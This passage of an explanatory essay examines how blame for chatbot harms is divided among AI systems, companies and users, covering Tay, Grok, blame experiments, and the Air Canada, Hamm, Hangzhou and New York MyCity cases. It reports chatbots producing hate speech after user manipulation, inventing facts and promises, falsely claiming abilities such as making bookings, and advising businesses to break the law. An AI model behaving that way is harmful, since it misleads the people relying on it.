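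Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that had learned its behaviour from the worst of humanity, and they blamed humanity or millennials. One asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had "just held up a mirror" to people. Others saw Tay as a threat and feared that nobody was in control. They referred to the Terminator films and their murderous computer network, Skynet. Most of the examples that Neff and Nagy print don't focus on Microsoft, although some users suspected a plot to manipulate them.

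Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets fell under each theme. They also looked only for tweets about Tay's behaviour and character, so the sample cannot show how many people regarded it as just bad software. They find both themes unsatisfying because Tay's output came from its designers, its code and its users together, which they call *symbiotic agency*. As evidence they point to XiaoIce, Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, which behaved acceptably among different users on different platforms. That comparison also counts against Microsoft, because if the chatbot's behaviour depended so heavily on its users, releasing it on Twitter was a risky decision. Several designers and bot-makers argued this at the time.

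### The dispute among commentators

Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noticed within days that the press was focusing on the people who talked to Tay rather than its designers. He had some sympathy for the designers, because rules of politeness vary too much between cultures and situations for anyone to program them all in advance, and preventing a system from learning bad things may also prevent it from learning good ones.

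But Scherer saw practical problems with blaming whoever "taught" the machine. A learning system can take in so much text that tracing a remark to its source could be very hard. Thousands of people might have contributed to the remark, none of them enough to deserve punishment, and some might not have known that a machine was learning from them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. His argument is strongest for a chatbot that keeps learning from the public, as Tay did, and weaker for the "repeat after me" trick, where the transcript shows who supplied the words.

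Alex Champandard, who worked in AI, wrote on Twitter that blaming people who write bots would halt progress in creative AI, since nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that he had confused a tool with something made with it. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building chatbots and 4 per cent of its customers had built abusive ones, she argued, it would make sense to condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had built and invited the public to talk to, so in her view it was strictly Microsoft's responsibility.

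This distinction is useful, but modern chatbots blur it. A developer that rents out a model resembles the seller of the kit, and a business that puts its own persona on the model resembles the customer. Grok's image tool is a harder case because it is both a product that xAI runs itself and a tool for making pictures.

Bryson praised Microsoft for owning up in Lee's apology. The philosopher David Gunkel disagreed. He argued that Microsoft had apologised only for its lack of foresight, which left the hate speech itself as Tay's fault. He compared the company to a parent who apologises for a badly behaved daughter and puts her in a time-out. Gunkel read the apology more closely than Bryson did. But Lee had blamed the attackers, not Tay, so the apology is weak evidence for Gunkel's larger claim that people had begun to accept "it was the computer's fault" as an explanation.

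### From human-like cues to blame of the machine

Psychologists have proposed a mechanism that would support Gunkel's worry. In their account, a name, a face or a chatty manner leads people to perceive more of a mind in a machine, and so to blame it more. Having found one culprit, they blame the company less.

*Mind perception* here covers *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and *experience*, the capacity to feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people credit AI systems with moderate agency and little experience.

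Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested all three steps. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that either censored important news or put high-status people first in the queue for Covid vaccines. Some also read a description of the AI as a person. In the vaccine story, it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and Star Wars and owned a dog. Those who read such a description rated the AI's mind at 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.31 for the others. A second experiment, with 101 people and an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, found a gap of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the conventions of psychology.

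So the first step holds, but the human touches did not persuade many people. Even with a dog and a favourite film, the AI scored below the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, participants also read that the AI had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions, so their answers partly repeated the text. People often say the opposite when they explain their judgments in their own words. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that participants more often denied that AIs had agency, and regarded them as programmed and therefore as not meaning any harm.

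For the second step, Joo first asked 180 people about stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 more percentage points of blame for the AI. But the AI's average share was under 8 per cent, compared with 40 for the programmer and 35 for the company. In the vaccine and censorship experiment, where people rated each party's fault from 1 to 7, the personal description had a small effect, raising the AI's score from 2.36 to 3.03.

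Older work has similar findings. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven incidents from the news, including an AI beauty-contest judge that picked mostly light-skinned winners. People who perceived more mind in the AI also considered its conduct more wrong and more intentional. Telling participants about the AI's algorithm slightly raised the amount of mind they perceived in it, so a technical explanation may not stop people from attributing a mind to AI.

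Two larger bodies of evidence suggest that seeing a mind in a machine explains little of why people blame it. In the more recent, an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI system that deleted a company's files. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. Yet those who saw more agency or experience in AI hardly blamed it more. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and either could be due to chance. The test is imperfect because the questions about minds concerned the AI systems that participants used every day, not the ones in the cases. Still, it suggests that many people blame an AI without thinking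 of it as a person.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in all. In one story, an AI rejected a job applicant. In others, it made a patient with signs of a heart attack or kidney failure wait eight hours, and in some versions the patient died. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason, for example that the applicant was a woman, participants blamed the developer and the deployer more, but their blame of the AI barely changed. Participants who thought it made no sense to blame a machine gave the AI almost no blame, while those who thought it did make sense blamed the AI about as much as the humans.

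That finding is partly circular, since the researchers inferred people's views from the reasons they wrote for the same judgment. Somebody who writes that the system is to blame has presumably just given it a high score. Lima and colleagues also tried to change people's views by telling some of them that the AI had learned its decisions without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how independent they thought the AI was. People seem to already have opinions about machines that one sentence in a story does not change.

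An AI's actions in a story affect how much people blame it much more than its hobbies do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied who had chosen the hacking. When the user had ordered it, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. They blamed the AI no more when it also set its own goal and sought money to gain power.

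The pattern fits the public reaction to Tay quite well. People who believed that users had told Tay what to say would blame the users, whatever they thought of Tay's personality. The pattern may also explain why the parties care so much about who started a conversation, as in the dispute over whether Grok had praised Hitler unprovoked.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The third step matters most for companies, and the results on it conflict. In Joo's work, they depend on how participants had to answer. In the first and third studies, participants divided blame into shares that had to add up to 100 per cent, and the company's share was lower among those who perceived more mind in the AI or had read the personal description. In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and the company's score was slightly higher when the AI had a personality (6.04 against 5.63 out of 7),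 though that difference may be due to chance.

The figures from the third study, about the violent videos, show where the blame went:

| Party | Share of blame, plain AI | Share of blame, AI with a name and hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

Because the shares of blame add up to a fixed total, a rise in one forces a fall in another, but the company's share did not have to be the one that fell. It fell 6.3 points, more than the AI's rose, and the programmer's share rose too. The evidence is weak, however. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither the AI's gain nor the company's loss would be statistically significant. And even an AI with a name and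 hobbies got less than half as much blame as the company.

When people can give each party as much blame as they like, blaming the machine mostly does not reduce the blame they give the company. Lima and colleagues found that people who stressed the machine's own role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Perhaps some of them treated the AI and its developer as one party, or saw the developer as a boss who answers for a subordinate. In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This lowered participants' ratings of the human user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. People may therefore divide a limited amount of blame among the humans in a story and judge the machine separately.

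But that does not explain everything, because a change to the machine can also lower the user's blame. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when the AI that had chosen to hack was split into a language model that made the plan and a separate program that carried it out. Participants had not been asked to make their scores add up to a fixed total.

People who share a task with a machine also seem to receive less blame. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, found that participants faulted humans who monitored an AI less than humans who acted alone, and warned that people could use AIs as scapegoats. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), which covers self-driving vehicles and robot soldiers, reports that participants shifted blame to other parties as the human driver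 or soldier became less involved in the harm. Neither result shows that companies escape blame, and in the second study a company might be one of the parties that received more of it.

A company can also avoid extra blame for a chatbot's moral violation without its existing blame falling. When Shank and DeSanti compared stories with and without a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong after a violation, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmer or the users.

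Studies show that chatbot users can hold several parties responsible at once. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes participants' reactions to manipulative chatbot replies. Many blamed the company, some blamed the model, others blamed users who "just blindly trust" it, and some held the model and the company jointly responsible. The answers varied with the fault. When the problem was the chatbot's opaque reasoning, 13 participants named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

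American juries also often have to divide a fixed total of fault, in percentages, and they cannot assign any to a machine. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment around this restriction. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

One participant, for example, had assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the deployer answers for its own system, removing the AI should raise the deployer's share to 55. If the AI's share is divided among the others in proportion, the victim should get about 12, the deployer 47 and the user 41. Without the AI, this participant instead gave the victim 25, the deployer 30 and the user 45. The deployer's share fell, and the victim's more than doubled, which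 can reduce the victim's compensation.

That was an extreme case. Under the first standard, which assumes that the deployer should inherit all of the AI's fault, at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Under the second, more lenient standard, this happened in 26 of 95. The lower figure seems the better guide to how people think, because it doesn't rely on that assumption. Even the lower figure may include some noise, since people who divide fault twice rarely give identical answers, and no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list.

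Still, the result suggests that "I blame the AI" is not always shorthand for "I blame the company". One participant gave 65 per cent of the fault to the AI that had deleted the files and did not want to blame its deployer separately, because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another thought the AI's fault depended on the deployer's, because the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to repeat confidential material. Participants also blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the deployer had contributed to the harm (about 38 per cent of verdicts) than in the two where it had not (about 13 per cent). Many people therefore seem to blame the AI and its deployer together, and have difficulty when they must express that blame in percentages.

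### Headlines with the model as the subject

News reports commonly make the model the subject of the sentence, as in "Tay denied the Holocaust" or "Grok praised Hitler". This is reasonable because the wording is short and describes what users saw on their screens. On the first day, a reporter usually can't know whether the cause was a user's trick, a line in the system prompt or the training. "xAI praised Hitler" would be worse because it suggests that somebody at the company wrote the words. Critics of the companies write this way too. Scherer refers to Tay as "her", and so do Neff and Nagy, who explain that they are following Microsoft's usage.

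The argument against describing a failure as something the machine did is that the description can take the place of an explanation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car's "poor judgment", a phrase that leaves out the developers, the company and the operators. It argues that even the term "algorithmic bias" can obscure the fact that people chose the data and the design. At worst, companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

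However, a company does not always want to blame the machine. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth let an algorithm deny patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The explanation that suits a company depends on the accusation, and a company accused of leaving nobody in charge will want to show that its staff made the decisions.

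It is uncertain how much a headline changes readers' minds. Joo gave the AI a whole personality and shifted blame by only a few points, so a single verb in a headline probably has less effect. Repetition over months might have more, but an experiment with one short story cannot measure that. In all three studies by Lima and colleagues, people who mentioned the developer or the deployer when explaining their verdict on the AI blamed the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already blamed the humans may have been the ones who mentioned them. Still, a reporter can easily add who built the chatbot, who ran it and what had changed that day, which might lead readers to blame the AI less.

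Wording that blames the chatbot is hardest to defend when the report quotes an account of the failure that the chatbot generated. In January 2026, news outlets presented apologies that Grok had generated for its sexualised images as though they were genuine statements, and critics objected. A language model writes an apology when a user asks for one, and will often write a defiant refusal if asked for that instead. Neither text shows that anyone at xAI has investigated the failure, regrets it or has promised to fix it.

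The outlets had some excuse, because Grok's account on X contains both company statements and generated replies, such as the one about a "rogue employee". Reporters can usually tell them apart by checking whether the post answers a user's request, and they can ask the company whether it stands by the text.

A generated apology may also help the company. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' apologies, cites earlier work in which robots that accepted fault kept users' trust better than robots that blamed others. Its own participants, however, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible sources of an error. Readers of a headline in which Grok apologises have less information. They could easily have concluded that the company was sorry, when X's first official response was a warning to users.

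## Businesses answering for their customer-service bots

However widely the public spreads the blame for a chatbot's mistake, a court has to order somebody to pay or dismiss the claim. The defendant is usually the business that put the chatbot on its website. The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), about an airline's discount for bereaved passengers. Air Canada's defence was much less developed than the argument often attributed to it, that its chatbot was a separate legal person.

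### A refund for a bereaved passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, titled "Bereavement travel", where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

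Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned from an employee that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the discount afterwards. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, one back to Vancouver for $845.38. He applied for the refund on 17 November.

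Months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

### How Moffatt proved negligent misrepresentation

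Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term *negligent misrepresentation*, which means a false statement, made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies and loses by it. The tribunal member who decided the case, Christopher Rivers, concluded that this was what the claim amounted to. Canadian law requires a claimant to prove five things, and Rivers found for Moffatt on all of them:

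1. *Duty of care.* Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. *An untrue or misleading statement.* The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own web page, and the airline's representative had already admitted that it was misleading.
3. *Carelessness.* Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should trust one page more than another, or check one against the other.
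4. *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt believed the chatbot, and had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. *Loss.* Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers thought this fitted Moffatt's behaviour, which included asking about the discount beforehand and pursuing the refund for months.

The finding of carelessness has the least evidence. Rivers had no information about who wrote the chatbot's answers, how Air Canada tested them or how often anyone checked them. He inferred carelessness from the contradiction and the airline's failure to explain it. That seems fair when the subject is the company's own refund policy, which it can look up. It would be harsher if the customer had asked about, say, another country's visa rules.

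Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 for the tribunal's fees, $812.02 in all. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the same flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for that fare. Air Canada knew its own prices but had produced no other figure, so he assumed it had no evidence of a different one. He also refused to deduct the coupon, since Moffatt denied having accepted it.

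His arithmetic contains two small mistakes. The two fares he lists add up to $1,640.36, $10 more than the total he used. He had changed Moffatt's correct subtraction. He also added up the outward flight's taxes and charges incorrectly.

| | In the decision | Recalculated from the same figures |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Outward flight at the bereavement fare | $474.23 | $464.23 |
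| Return flight at the bereavement fare | $505.25 | $505.25 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both mistakes favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

### The "separate legal entity"

Rivers wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his own, but *A Word of Caution*, a summary by the law firm McMillan, states that Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) gives a similar account, which it attributes to the American Bar Association.

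By his account, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but gave no reason. This put the chatbot in the same category as the airline's human staff, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the chatbot was independent. The argument was still poor, because companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers. The wording reads a little like a standard contract term that stops employees from changing the fare rules, and someone may have copied it, but that is a guess.

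Rivers's paraphrase is reasonable as a criticism, because if the airline does not answer for the reply and no employee wrote it, only the chatbot is left. But since the argument comes from a paraphrase, the case is weak evidence that companies plead the *autonomous-AI defence* in court, arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted on its own. The clinic in the German case below came much closer to doing so.

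The case may not involve a language model. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply, with its link and 90-day deadline, could easily have been a stock answer that an employee had written and nobody had updated. PYMNTS lists the case under chatbot "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model generates, but nothing in the decision supports that. Rivers did not need to know whether a model wrote the reply, since in his view a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's replies.

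### The limits of a small-claims ruling

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims worth up to $5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. It can accept evidence that a court would exclude. Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order like one from the provincial court, but Rivers's reasoning does not bind other judges. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman called the reasoning an "incremental development" of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which is about right.

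No supplier was a party to the case, so Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot's maker owed anything to Moffatt or the airline. Disputes between a business and its chatbot supplier depend largely on their contract.

Air Canada might have done better if it had produced the relevant part of its tariff, the document that contains its conditions of carriage. It relied on the tariff without doing so, and Rivers remarked that such an experienced litigant should know better. If the airline had produced a term denying all refunds after travel, he would have had to consider whether the term bound a passenger who had probably never read it, and whether it also covered the airline's own careless statements about it. The airline could still have lost on either point.

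A disclaimer would have mattered mainly to the fourth element, reasonable reliance. Rivers reasoned in part that the site gave Moffatt no indication of which part to trust. A line beside the reply stating that only the "Bereavement travel" page contained the rules would have done so. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would be weaker, because customers still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Neither notice would prove that the airline had taken care over its answers, though the line pointing to the correct page would be some evidence of it.

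### A German clinic's imaginary specialists

German judges considered several of these arguments in 2026. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, sells beauty treatments. Its two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors, but neither has qualified as a specialist. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. In two further answers it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. It ended each answer by offering an appointment.

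The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the company a warning letter and then sued it in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm for misleading advertising. It didn't need to find a patient who had lost money, because it wanted an order to stop the claims. The company admitted that the answers were false but denied that they were its own commercial conduct. Its main arguments were that:

- the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on the answers, and nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused them;
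- an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only the company's own website texts and FAQs, which contained no such claim;
- people know that AI makes mistakes, and would also have looked at the doctors' profiles on the site.

The court rejected all three on 12 May 2026. It treated the chatbot as a technical means that the company used to talk to customers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held in 2021 that a business acts through software that assembles contracts without human involvement, and the Hamm judges saw no important legal difference. They also held that the company was responsible for the firm it had hired. They found no evidence that people generally distrust AI and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The judges added that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers distrusted its answers.

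The court cited the company's fixes as evidence that it had control over the chatbot. After the warning letter, the company had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and added a filter that removed the word from its replies. The court reasoned that if the company could do this so easily afterwards, it could have done it before the launch.

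That argument relies partly on hindsight, since blocking a known error is much easier than predicting one. The court responded that the question was an obvious one. People choosing a cosmetic doctor can be expected to ask about qualifications, and the company advertised the qualifications of its employees who really were specialists. The fix was also rather crude, because a filter on "Facharzt" presumably blocks true answers about those employees. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for falsehoods that a user draws out with leading questions.

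The company may have to pay up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition of the claims, and it owes the association €260 for the warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) pairs this judgment with Moffatt and suggests that courts may be making companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots say on their websites. This describes the German case better than the Canadian one. In Hamm, the association did not have to prove fault, although the judges added that the company would also have lost under a test of care. In Moffatt, Rivers applied a negligence test, which a company with good records of its testing might pass. The law firm HÄRTING, in *A chatbot gone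 astray*, points out that businesses cannot foresee every answer and may first learn of an infringement when it happens. DLA Piper found no similar American decision by June 2026.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for a company whose chatbot had invented a fact and a compensation scheme. The judgment was not public when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) was written, so accounts of the case rely on what the court released. The most detailed is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) from 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province.

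On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the app repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he gave it the university's official admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that both developed the model and ran the app.

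The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person under Chinese law and cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for making or communicating a promise of this kind.
- Neither general social attitudes nor business customs gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
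- Nothing showed that the company had told the outside world that it would be bound by what the model generated.

Liang also claimed that the false information had itself harmed him. The court required proof of fault for this claim because it classed the chatbot as a service, not a product. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no single use to test its quality against, that its answers are not normally very dangerous, and that the company can't foresee or control them well enough. It also thought that liability without fault might hold back the industry. That last reason is a matter of economic policy, and a court in a country with different priorities could easily reject it.

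The company therefore had three duties of varying strictness. It had to screen strictly for content that the law forbids, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. One such method is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and includes them in the model's input. The court found that the company was not at fault because it used retrieval and had placed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. Liang also had no evidence that he had spent money or missed a chance to apply, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

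Hangzhou and Moffatt came out differently mostly because their facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about Air Canada's own refunds, on the site where it sold the tickets. A passenger would expect the airline to know its policy and to have put it there on purpose. Liang's app answered a question about somebody else's campus, then offered a large sum that no company would plausibly pay for a wrong answer. Moffatt believed the reply and bought tickets, whereas Liang was already arguing with the chatbot when it made the promise. Air Canada also offered no evidence of the care it had taken, while the Chinese company offered quite a lot.

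The legal questions differed as well. Rivers compensated Moffatt for a careless statement, as he could have done over an outdated leaflet, rather than enforcing the chatbot's words as a promise. The Hangzhou court first asked whether the company had made a promise and then, separately, whether it had been careless. Both tribunals rejected the idea that the chatbot could be a legal party in its own right. This worked against the Canadian airline, because it made the chatbot's statements the airline's own, but it helped the Chinese company, because a system that isn't a legal person cannot make a contract for its owner.

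The first of the Hangzhou court's four reasons is too broad on its own. A vending machine is not a legal person either, yet its owner is bound by the sales it makes. The second and fourth reasons are more useful because they depend on what the business has set the system up to do. An airline that uses a chatbot to explain its refund policy is using it to communicate its terms, so Moffatt might well have won even under the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, similarly concludes from recent Chinese rulings that courts will expect more of companies that have more control over the service and make more money from it.

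The courts in Hamm and Hangzhou seem to disagree about public trust in chatbots. The German judges thought that many people trust a machine's answers, while the Chinese judges thought it unreasonable to rely on a machine's promise. Neither court appears to have relied on survey evidence. Part of the conflict comes from the different facts, since a statement about a doctor's training is more believable than an offer of 100,000 yuan. According to CTILS, the Hangzhou court also said that services in fields such as health care must meet higher technical standards, so it might have treated a clinic's chatbot more strictly.

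### Bookings and bargains

Zhang's *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026), an article in China's Legal Daily, describes a diner in Zhenjiang who used an AI app to reserve a table in May 2026. The app confirmed the booking and gave the time and number of guests. On arrival, the diner learned that the restaurant did not take bookings through the app. The app's customer service then said the app could not pass information to restaurants.

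This was a general-purpose chatbot, like the one in Hangzhou, but its false statement was about what the app itself could do, which its operator certainly knew. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" seems a weak defence when the user is asking the service to perform a task rather than supply a fact about the world. Zhang Linghan, a law professor interviewed by the newspaper, argued that a platform cannot use hallucination as an excuse if it neglected its duties or led users to trust it unreasonably. When the reporter tried the app later, it replied that it could not make bookings but could explain how to. The operator could evidently correct the error once it knew about it, as the German clinic had done.

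A business may also want to withdraw an offer its chatbot has made. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer revoked its AI chatbot's buy-back offer in June 2026 because it was too good. Moffatt would give such a customer limited help, because negligent misrepresentation compensates for losses from relying on a statement, and a customer who has not yet sold the car or spent any money may have lost very little. To get the price offered, the customer would need to show a contract, and the dealer could answer that it had withdrawn the offer before anyone accepted it, or that the price was an obvious mistake. The Hangzhou court's questions about what the business had set the chatbot up to do would matter here, because a dealer that lets a chatbot quote prices for used cars is inviting customers to take those prices seriously.

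### The regulator's comparison with employees

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, warns businesses that if an AI agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". An *agent* here is a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and the guidance covers both customer queries and refunds. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the business is responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it.

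Air Canada had also compared its chatbot to its staff, but to deny liability. The CMA uses the same comparison to explain why the business is liable. The comparison is practical because businesses already know that they must train and supervise staff. It fits mistakes less well, since an employee who misunderstands the refund policy may misinform a few dozen customers before a colleague notices, whereas a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

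The guidance is the regulator's view of existing law, not a ruling on any incident. But the CMA can directly fine companies that breach consumer law up to £300,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. This power matters because few people will spend months pursuing a claim worth a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did. If a chatbot misinforms ten thousand customers and three sue, the company may find it cheaper to pay the three than to repair the chatbot. A fine or an injunction like the one in Hamm changes that calculation without any customer having to go to court.

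From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This rule might not have helped Moffatt, who spoke to an employee on the first day but apparently had no reason to ask whether the chatbot was right.

### New York City's MyCity bot

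Public bodies deploy chatbots too, and people have more reason to trust advice from a government than from most other sources. In October 2023 New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, the city's programme of online services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

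In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot and found that it often advised businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists some of its answers, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are generally illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

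Earlier that month Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a public panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that a city could not risk losing people's trust even once. By then his department's bot had been online for about five months. An executive of Nuvalence, which had worked on the bot with Kim's office, told the same panel to "expect some bumps".

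Adams acknowledged the errors and kept the bot online. His chief adviser compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, a route-finding site that also improved with time. The comparison does not work very well, because a driver usually notices a wrong turn, whereas a shopkeeper who follows wrong advice about tips may learn of the mistake only when workers complain. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

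The city's first visible remedy was a stronger disclaimer, which called the bot "a beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could. A court deciding whether someone had reasonably relied on the bot would have had both statements to consider. The disclaimer also contradicted the bot's purpose, since business owners used the bot to find out what the rules were. The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the bot would answer.

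The reasoning in *Moffatt* would be hard to use against the city. In that case, the person the chatbot misled was also the one who lost money. If an employer had followed the MyCity bot's advice on tips, the workers would have lost money without ever using the bot, and their claim would have been against the employer. The employer could then have tried to recover the money from the city, but American courts are reluctant to make governments pay for mistaken advice, even from an official, so the employer could have ended up paying for the bot's mistake.

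In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the city's chatbot as he looked for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He blamed his predecessor's administration and its spending, not the model or Microsoft. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* also concluded that the city had managed the wider MyCity programme poorly and supervised its contracts badly, after spending $100 million on it. By 4 February the chatbot was offline, and a notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended".

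## Lawsuits against developers over deaths and injuries

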